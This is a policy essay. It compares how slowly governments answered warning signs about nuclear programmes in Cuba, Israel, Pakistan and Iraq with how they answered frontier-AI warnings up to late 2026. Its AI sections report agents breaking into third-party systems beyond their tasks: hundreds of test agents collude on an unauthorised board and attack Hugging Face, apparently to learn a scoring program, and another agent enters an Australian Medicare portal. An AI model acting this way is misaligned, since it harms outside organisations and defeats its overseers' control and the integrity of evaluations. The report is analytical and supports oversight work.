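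The background paper gives the weather as the only cause, but it dates from February 1963, when the administration was anxious to show it had found the missiles as early as it reasonably could. Holland writes that McCone went along with this explanation in public, although he had objected strongly to the restrictions in October.

The first major response came on 22 October, a week after the discovery, when Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. On 13 September he had committed himself to act by telling reporters that the United States would respond if Cuba acquired the means to attack it, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*. CIA analysts had noticed a weakness in this condition. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, describes a middle ground in which the character of the build-up was open to interpretation. The photographs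 of 14 October left little room for doubt, because they showed missiles that could reach Washington and were plainly offensive.

Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The blockade turned back 24 longer-range missiles that were still at sea.

Historians disagree about how much the lost weeks mattered. Holland quotes Raymond Garthoff's view that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would not have changed Kennedy's situation. Morgan thinks it would have left more time for diplomacy. Holland himself considers a discovery a week to ten days later, when the CIA would have judged some missiles ready to fire and Kennedy might have had to settle on worse terms.

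An early reconnaissance flight would have been far safer than an early attack. Perkovich (2018), in *The Other Terrifying Lesson of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, points out that Cuba had more than 100 short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about, intended for use against an invading force. Washington also counted 8,000 to 10,000 Soviet personnel when there were about 42,000. If Kennedy had invaded in September on McCone's correct hunch about Moscow's plans, he might have started a nuclear war.

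### Israel's reactor at Dimona, 1958–69

Israel began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958, with secret French help. U-2 aircraft photographed the site that year. In June 1959 an American diplomat in Oslo learned that Norway was selling Israel heavy water, which reactors of this type need. No one in Washington connected these reports until late 1960, when an American nuclear scientist who had visited Israel told officials he thought it was building a large reactor. On 8 December an intelligence estimate concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the project. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Avner Cohen and William Burr, National Security Archive, 2015) includes many of the documents, among them an official review from January 1961 which found that some of the relevant information had been available since 1958.

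Israeli officials had variously described the site to Americans as a textile plant and a metallurgical research centre. After newspapers reported the secret, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament on 21 December 1960 that it was a research reactor for peaceful purposes. When he met Kennedy in May 1961, he said its purposes were peaceful for the time being, which did not rule out a later change.

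Kennedy's officials asked to see the reactor for themselves. Two American scientists visited in May 1961 and found it consistent with Israel's description. The next visit, in September 1962, lasted about 40 minutes. But a research reactor can also make plutonium for a bomb, so the telling evidence of a weapons programme would have been a plant to separate the plutonium from used fuel. Israel built one underground at Dimona and never showed it to the Americans. Visitors were therefore almost as likely to find an innocent-looking reactor if Israel had a weapons programme as if it did not.

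The first response that threatened Israel with a penalty came in 1963, when Kennedy wrote to Ben-Gurion on 18 May that American support could be seriously jeopardised if the United States could not get reliable information about Dimona. He repeated the threat in July to Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol. Eshkol agreed in August to allow visits, and Kennedy was killed in November. American scientists visited Dimona about once a year from 1964 to 1969, on terms that Israel largely controlled. Cohen concludes in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) that Israel put together its first crude devices just before the war of June 1967. The scientists visited twice more after that and reported no evidence of weapons.

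By 1969 Richard Nixon's officials believed that Israel had the bomb or could soon assemble one. They considered holding back Phantom fighters that Israel had bought, but Nixon decided against it. He met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September 1969, and no record of their conversation has been released. Historians infer from later documents that the two leaders agreed that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon, and that the United States would end the visits and stop pressing Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

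Israel had promised for years not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told a Pentagon official that a weapon had not been introduced if nobody had tested or announced it. Under that definition, Israel could have the bomb without breaking its promise. The assurance let Nixon tolerate the weapon without publicly accepting it.

Firmer action might not have worked. Israel's leaders thought the country's survival was at stake, and a real American threat to abandon it might have made them want a bomb more. An earlier discovery would have given Washington a better chance, because in 1958 and 1959 it could have pressed France and Norway before they delivered what Israel needed.

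### Pakistan, 1979–90

By 1978 Western governments had evidence that Pakistan was buying parts for a plant to enrich uranium, the other main route to a bomb. The United States responded quickly. In April 1979 President Jimmy Carter cut off most aid, as the Symington Amendment of 1976 required for countries that imported enrichment equipment without full international safeguards. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan as a route for arms to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed President Ronald Reagan to waive the amendment for six years, and he agreed a $3.2 billion aid package for Pakistan.

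Pakistan's military ruler, Mohammed Zia-ul-Haq, repeatedly told the Americans that he was not building a bomb. In 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a retired general, to show him intelligence showing that he was. Zia denied it, and Walters reported that either Zia did not know about the programme or he was a superb liar. In September 1984 Reagan asked Zia to keep uranium enrichment below 5%, a level suited to power stations and far short of the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. Zia agreed, but within about two years American intelligence indicated that Pakistan had gone well beyond that limit.

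Few officials believed Zia's assurances. A State Department analysis from June 1983, now declassified, found unambiguous evidence that Pakistan was pursuing nuclear weapons. But the assurances still gave the administration cover, because it could cite them to Congress when it asked for more aid.

In 1984 some senators proposed making aid to Pakistan conditional on the president certifying each year that the country neither possessed a nuclear explosive device nor was developing one. The administration could not have truthfully certified this. In August 1985 Congress instead passed the milder Pressler Amendment, which barred military aid and sales in any year unless the president certified that Pakistan did not possess a device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one.

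This was a legal trigger, but the president could avoid setting it off by reading "possess" narrowly. Government lawyers held that Pakistan did not possess a device if it had made the parts but not assembled them. In its certification letters, the White House told Congress that the test was possession, and that Pakistan's efforts to develop the means to make a weapon were a separate matter. The programme could therefore advance for years without setting off the trigger. The president also made the finding himself, and a finding against Pakistan would have hurt his own policy in Afghanistan.

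By 1987 the distinction had become hard to maintain. In March newspapers published an interview in which Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran the enrichment programme, said that Pakistan had the bomb, and Zia told *Time* magazine that his country could build one whenever it wished. In July American customs agents arrested a Pakistani-born Canadian, Arshad Pervez, for trying to buy a special steel used in enrichment machines. Another law, the Solarz Amendment, required an end to aid in such cases. Reagan found that Pakistan had broken it and then waived the penalty. He and his successor, George H. W. Bush, made the certification required by the Pressler Amendment every year up to and including 1989.

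In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and military aid stopped. The United States refused to deliver F-16 fighters that Pakistan had paid for. By then, new intelligence suggested that Pakistan had gone further in making bomb cores, and Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. Bush had still certified eight months after they left, so the withdrawal cannot be the whole explanation, but a president who still needed Pakistan might have interpreted the new intelligence more leniently. Pakistan kept its programme and tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

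Reagan had a reasonable case. He thought that driving the Soviet Union out of Afghanistan mattered more than stopping a bomb that Pakistan might well have built anyway, and the 1979 cut-off had not stopped the programme. The Pressler Amendment may also have given Pakistan a reason to leave its weapons unassembled and untested while aid continued. But if officials can interpret a trigger so that it has not been met, it will take effect only when they are ready for it. A clause that stopped aid at 5% enrichment would have been harder to evade, because enrichment can be measured through inspections or chemical samples. It might also have ended the alliance in the middle of the Afghan war, which is presumably why Congress did not insist on anything so strict.

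### Iraq, 2002–03

Iraq did not have the programme that officials feared. The signals had innocent explanations or came from false reports. In 2001 American intelligence intercepted aluminium tubes on their way to Iraq. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets. From late 2001 foreign intelligence services passed on reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. An Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons.

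Iraq denied having any such programmes. It accepted the return of inspectors in September 2002, admitted them in November and delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December. The denials were essentially true, but they were hard to believe because Iraq had concealed programmes in the past and still could not account for all its old stocks. Perkovich adds that Saddam Hussein welcomed the belief that he had such weapons because it made him look stronger at home and to his neighbours.

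The US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear judgement. By 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency had found that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets, and that the documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were forgeries. American officials tended to treat a clean inspection as a sign that Iraq hid things well. An official who reasons like this treats a clean inspection as equally likely whether or not Iraq has weapons (a likelihood ratio of 1), so clean inspections could not change his mind.

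Two official inquiries explained how weak evidence came to look strong. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* described "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying forward the doubts. The Silberman–Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed, reported in 2005 that nearly all the intelligence on mobile laboratories came from a source codenamed Curveball, whom it judged a fabricator. Secretary of State Colin Powell referred to several sources when he described the laboratories to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. Besides Curveball, they included a defector whom the Pentagon's intelligence agency had already marked as unreliable.

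Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a secret programme exists, then receives three reports, each of which would triple the odds on its own. If the reports are independent, the probability rises to about 87%. If all three trace back to one man, it rises only to about 43%, and if he is known to invent stories, it should stay close to 20%.

The first major response was also the most extreme one available. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, less than four months after the inspectors had started work. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The research group Iraq Body Count has counted well over 100,000 civilian deaths in the violence that followed the invasion.

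Better handling of the evidence might not have prevented the war, since some officials wanted to overthrow Saddam for other reasons. But more inspections in the spring of 2003 would have cost far less than a war, and inspectors had already begun to find out whether Iraq had banned weapons programmes.

### How long the responses took

The length of each delay depends on which signal is taken as the start. The table measures from evidence that officials could reasonably have acted on at the time. It treats Kennedy's threat to Israel as a costly response, although he never carried it out.

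| Case | Signal | First costly response | Time between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | Anti-aircraft sites photographed, 29 August 1962 | Blockade announced, 22 October 1962 | 54 days | Missiles withdrawn |
| Dimona | Site photographed, 1958 | Kennedy's threat, May 1963 | About 5 years | Israel had a weapon by 1967, by Cohen's account |
| Pakistan, first response | Enrichment purchases, 1978 | Aid cut off, April 1979 | About a year | Aid restored from 1981 |
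| Pakistan, second response | Khan's and Zia's claims, March 1987 | No certification, October 1990 | About 3½ years | Programme continued, tests in 1998 |
| Iraq | Intelligence estimate, October 2002 | Invasion, March 2003 | Under 6 months | No weapons found |

The delay for Cuba would be eight days if counted from the photographs of 14 October. The American government could therefore act quickly when the evidence was plain and Kennedy had already said what he would do. It also moved quickly against Iraq, where the evidence was bad. The long delays involved an ally and a partner in a war, and in both cases acting would have damaged a relationship that officials valued.

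Research on larger sets of cases suggests the same. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked another country's nuclear facilities, or considered it, between 1941 and 2000. It found that states were more likely to do either when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two had conflicting foreign policies. None of these factors measures the quality of the evidence. Iraq in 2003 meets all three conditions, although it falls outside the study's period. The study covers only attacks, and governments may decide on sanctions or inspections differently.

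*Misestimation* (2014), by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examined American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes and found that some overstated a programme's progress and others understated it. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first bomb in August 1949, though the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. American intelligence underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002. If the government had tried to correct for bias by raising every estimate, or by lowering every one, it would have corrected one of the Iraq errors and made the other worse.

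The four cases cannot show how often governments act too late, because historians and journalists remember them for what went wrong or nearly did. All four also involve the same government, which was unusually powerful and had unusually good intelligence. The cases also cannot establish what effect the assurances had, since nobody can know what would have happened without Dobrynin's in 1962 or Zia's in the 1980s.

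These cases also leave out quieter successes. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a plant from France that could have separated plutonium for a bomb. The United States warned that the purchase would put its alliance with South Korea and its help with civilian nuclear power at risk, and in January 1976 South Korea gave up the purchase. South Korea depended on American troops for its defence, so the threat was hard to ignore, and France had not yet delivered the plant.

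## How governments have responded to signals from frontier AI

Up to early December 2026, governments had answered most warning signals from frontier AI with advice, inquiries and voluntary agreements. Binding rules came slowly, mainly from the European Union and a few American states. The record covers less than four years and comes mostly from press reports and official announcements, whereas historians reconstructed the weapons cases from documents that governments released decades later. Parts of the AI record may therefore look different once more documents are public.

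### Signals and lags

The table lists each signal with the first response that legally bound developers or was otherwise costly. If there was no such response by early December 2026, the table lists the closest one.

| Signal | First response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4, March 2023 | US executive order making developers of the largest models report to the government, October 2023 | 7 months |
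| Heads of leading developers sign a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war as an extinction risk, May 2023 | EU duties on general-purpose models begin, August 2025 | 26 months |
| OpenAI rates its o1 model a "medium" risk for help with biological and similar weapons, September 2024 | California's SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | Over 15 months |
| British testers find the length of cyber task that models can complete doubling in under five months, February 2026 | Prime minister sets up a cabinet committee and calls for a G20 agreement, November 2026 | 9 months, nothing binding |
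| Claude Mythos Preview's cyber results, spring 2026 | Security advice to public bodies | Nothing binding |
| Hugging Face discloses an attack, 16 July 2026 | Inquiry by a US senator, by 11 September | 8 weeks, nothing binding |
| OpenAI tells an Australian agency of a break-in, 10 September 2026 | Australia announces mandatory rules, 10 November, with a bill due in 2027 | 2 months to the announcement |
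| Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development, 12 September 2026 | Voluntary White House accord, 29 September | 17 days, unenforceable |

The quickest response was also unenforceable. But the lack of new laws after the summer of 2026 doesn't yet show that governments were unusually slow. Fewer than five months had passed since the Hugging Face attack, and even President Joe Biden's executive order, which needed no vote in Congress, came seven months after GPT-4.

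The link between signal and response in the earlier pairings is loose. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later added duties for general-purpose models to the pending bill. A binding response can also be reversed. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

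### California's two bills

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

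California's legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how the technology was developing.

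So Newsom accepted the case for early action but rejected the bill's trigger. He asked for recommendations from a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. The group published its final report in June 2025, and on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of American rules on frontier AI, the law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, but it omits the first bill's shutdown requirement and general duty of care.

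The year's delay replaced a mix of what Casper and colleagues call substantive and process rules with almost purely process rules. Waiting looks reasonable on this evidence, because Newsom got a law with much broader support and there is no known disaster in 2025 that SB 1047 would have prevented.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to report when a model acted on its own, in ways no user requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, which he signed, a critical incident generally involves death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its own developer. A developer whose agents broke into someone else's computers without hurting anybody would therefore probably have had a stronger duty to report it under SB 1047 than under SB 53.

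### Advice after Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview alarmed security officials because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. They mostly responded by telling organisations to strengthen their defences. An Australian government advisory, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, described frontier AI as an expected "step change in capability" and warned of a "vulnerability storm".

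According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the same advisory also reassured government bodies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected. It urged them to put existing security measures in place instead, while noting that AI was cutting the time an attack takes from days to hours. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* likewise recommends faster software updates, replacing old equipment and rehearsing for incidents. Cyber Daily reports much the same list from the Five Eyes intelligence partners.

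This was sensible "no regret" advice, but it left the work to the possible victims. Because it required nothing of developers, it gave governments no new information about what was happening inside the companies.

Britain did have such information. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had found that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February 2026 the institute put the doubling time at under five months, and that stronger models released later were improving faster still. A government that needs twelve months to respond would have had to decide when models reached about a third of the dangerous level if the doubling time was eight months, and less than a fifth if it was under five.

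### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattack broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

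Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, which had set up the test, did not realise that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It then moved to contain them (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, OpenAI and the research group Redwood published their reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the networks of three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. These incidents were stronger evidence than the laboratory episodes of earlier years, because the networks were real and the developers had no wish to stage an attack on them. Politicians and the public reacted much more strongly in the autumn of 2026 than they had to any laboratory result, which suggests that they had earlier been discounting weak evidence rather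 than growing numb to such incidents. This is only rough evidence, because incidents had also become more frequent and developers were now raising the alarm, which may also explain the stronger reaction.

US Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI by 11 September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating several developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

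### The Medicare portal

By the time of the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government system, and nobody had noticed. The agent was running inside the company, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC), it tried to get unpublished data from the country's health statistics institute and failed. It then turned to a portal that the agency Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

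Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June–12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August–10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10–19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from 11 September, staff at Services Australia |
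| 19–24 September | 5 | Also the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials |

OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Hugging Face attack probably prompted that search, without which the Medicare incident might have stayed hidden for much longer. OpenAI then waited 29 days to tell Services Australia, during which anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

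OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Security staff began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until nine days after the email. Meanwhile, some government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026).

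According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early September, about a week before the company notified the government. The meeting looks awkward in hindsight because OpenAI's security team had already logged the breach, though that does not show that Altman knew of it.

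At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had delayed because "we wanted to understand more of the facts", but had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

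The standard of evidence Kwon described was too high for a warning to a website's owner. If such a warning is wrong, the owner wastes only a few hours checking. OpenAI should have sent one as soon as a break-in seemed reasonably likely.

On 10 November, Australia's Albanese government proposed mandatory safety and security rules for frontier developers, a new regulator to enforce them, independent testing and rapid reporting of incidents. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft law or starting date and did not define which companies or models the rules would cover. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. It plans to introduce the bill in 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator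 after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and had acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications minor. He was probably right about both. The agent did little damage, but the incident was good evidence that agents could break into government systems unnoticed, and a government that waited for a serious loss would have ignored it. His response was also unlikely to be a false alarm in the ordinary sense, because nobody disputed that the break-in had happened. Ministers could still overreact, for example by writing a criminal offence so broad that companies become afraid to look for incidents. A parliamentary committee tried to reduce that danger by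 recommending in its final report that regulators should not be able to penalise a company on the basis of disclosures it is required to make (Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026).

### Washington's answer

American officials heard the warnings directly from the developers and their staff. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asked for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. OpenAI also paused some of its training during these months.

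Trump rejected the idea within two days. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). On 26 September he said the United States would not be putting on brakes.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. On the same day, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, he ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to oversee them. These measures are useful, and an honest auditor could give the public better information than a press release. Trump called the accord "morally binding",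 but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It also does not address the pace of development, which was the main subject of Amodei's essay.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it will also review how agencies learn of AI-related break-ins and other failures, which is relevant to what went wrong in Australia. One of the force's leaders is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, so he is responsible both for investigating the developers and for helping to keep them ahead of foreign competitors.

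If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 over those 120 days. A good report is worth that wait, provided someone then acts on it.

Congress had passed no binding rules by late November, though members of both parties had proposed independent audits, incident reporting and powers to suspend dangerous systems. In that month's elections, the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin, who argues for stronger rules in the podcast *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for their win. He cites polling in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But overriding a president's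 veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and he doubts that a strong bill could get them. He is more hopeful about incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

States have gone further. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Tam notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

### Britain's change of priorities

When Andy Burnham became British prime minister in July 2026, AI seemed a largely peripheral issue for him, according to the *Financial Times*. He later admitted that others had to persuade him to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in early October his government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. A few days later the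 AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised greater safeguards (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten things Britain lacks. They include statutory powers to get access to models, controls on training and internal deployment, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to stop a dangerous system.

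The following week, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take online services down, and people claiming benefits and pensions lost access to their accounts. UK AISI's directors then wrote to Burnham on 29 November that they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also warned that no reliable evidence showed that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

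Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for the agreement, including human control and openness about risks. None of these steps places any obligation on developers. If the length of cyber task that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would be about five times as long by the leaders' summit in November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit.

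The attack and the letter seem to have changed Burnham's mind. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, gives him some credit but thinks it "reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long". The criticism is partly fair, because UK AISI had measured the faster trend in cyber skill in February. But Burnham had been in office for only four months, and the letter describes a different signal, the growing use of AI to build new AI models.

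Burnham may also have relied on a weak example. While investigators were still at work, he inferred from the speed and nature of the attack that AI tools had helped the attackers. He also told MPs that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined, but some of that rise may come from victims being quicker to suspect AI. If investigators find that the attackers did not use AI, his next warning will be harder to believe.

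### Who reassured whom

In 2026 the companies building frontier AI often raised the alarm themselves, whereas in the weapons cases the party building the capability denied it and the other government had to decide whether to believe the denial. Trump and some of his officials were less worried than company heads such as Amodei and Altman. Executives also disagreed with one another. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down, although he also said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

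Developers' warnings can serve their interests, as the earlier discussion of Anthropic's call for a pause showed, but their admissions are better evidence. When OpenAI told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, it invited lawsuits, investigations and a hostile hearing. A company that only wanted to make its products sound powerful could have found a less risky way. *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (SBS News, 2026) covers the public apology that preceded the hearing.

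Some of the reassurance came from the governments that had missed the incidents. Marles said in November that the Australian review showed the country had "really good cybersecurity protections in place", and that Australians should feel enormous confidence in them. The government has not published the full review, apparently for reasons of national security, so outsiders cannot check this. His claim is also hard to reconcile with Kwon's evidence. If an agency could not have discovered a break-in by itself, the absence of other known break-ins is almost as likely if its systems are insecure as if they are secure.

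Anthropic's assurance to the same hearing deserves more weight. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had found no case of its models entering Australian government systems without permission, "and we have looked". The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly Anthropic looked. OpenAI said its own search covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day.

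Developers' risk ratings can also reassure. A company sets a threshold, tests its own model and announces that the model falls below it. OpenAI's medium risk rating for o1 in 2024 was a warning that the model could help experts more than its predecessors could, but it also meant that OpenAI's own rules allowed the model's release. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A reader who checks only whether the model crossed the threshold will be reassured and miss the serious warning in the same document.

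Ratings can also lag behind events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI first rated a model "Critical", its highest cyber level, on 1 September. That model was GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI began releasing a restricted version of it two days later. The earlier ratings may still have been correct, because an attack by hundreds of agents during a test may not meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical". But a government relying only on the ratings would have had no sign in July that anything had changed.

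### The case for holding back

Not all opponents of new restrictions in the autumn of 2026 thought that AI was safe. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, while being first would put the country in a better position to deal with them. *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Trump has similarly argued that a slowdown could hand Chinese companies an advantage. If they are right, restricting American developers has a large drawback that supporters of restrictions tend to leave out, and acting on a false alarm might lose the country its lead before anyone discovered the mistake.

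Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) adds American conservatives' arguments that federal overregulation would stifle innovation and that claims about imminent attacks by rogue AI are often based more on science fiction than on the actual state of the technology.

The claim about science fiction was out of date when Townhall published it on 5 October. By then OpenAI had admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal. The claim is still a fair objection to the idea that such agents are conscious or about to take over the world, which the incidents do not show.

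The argument about rivals is much stronger, but it applies mainly to measures that slow development. A duty to tell a website's owner about a break-in would hardly delay an American company, and OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would accept one. A lead also matters less if others can copy the models. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government can steal American developers' models and is doing so. If so, the first country to build a dangerous model may not be the only one to have it for long, and better security would protect both the American lead and everybody's safety.

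Newsom's objection to SB 1047 has held up in a different way, because the harm in 2026 came from how companies were using and testing their agents as well as from how capable the underlying models were. A rule based only on model size would miss much of that. His critics can reply that smaller models caused none of the incidents that alarmed governments most. Those incidents involved the companies the bill was aimed at.

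### Whether reassurance caused the delay

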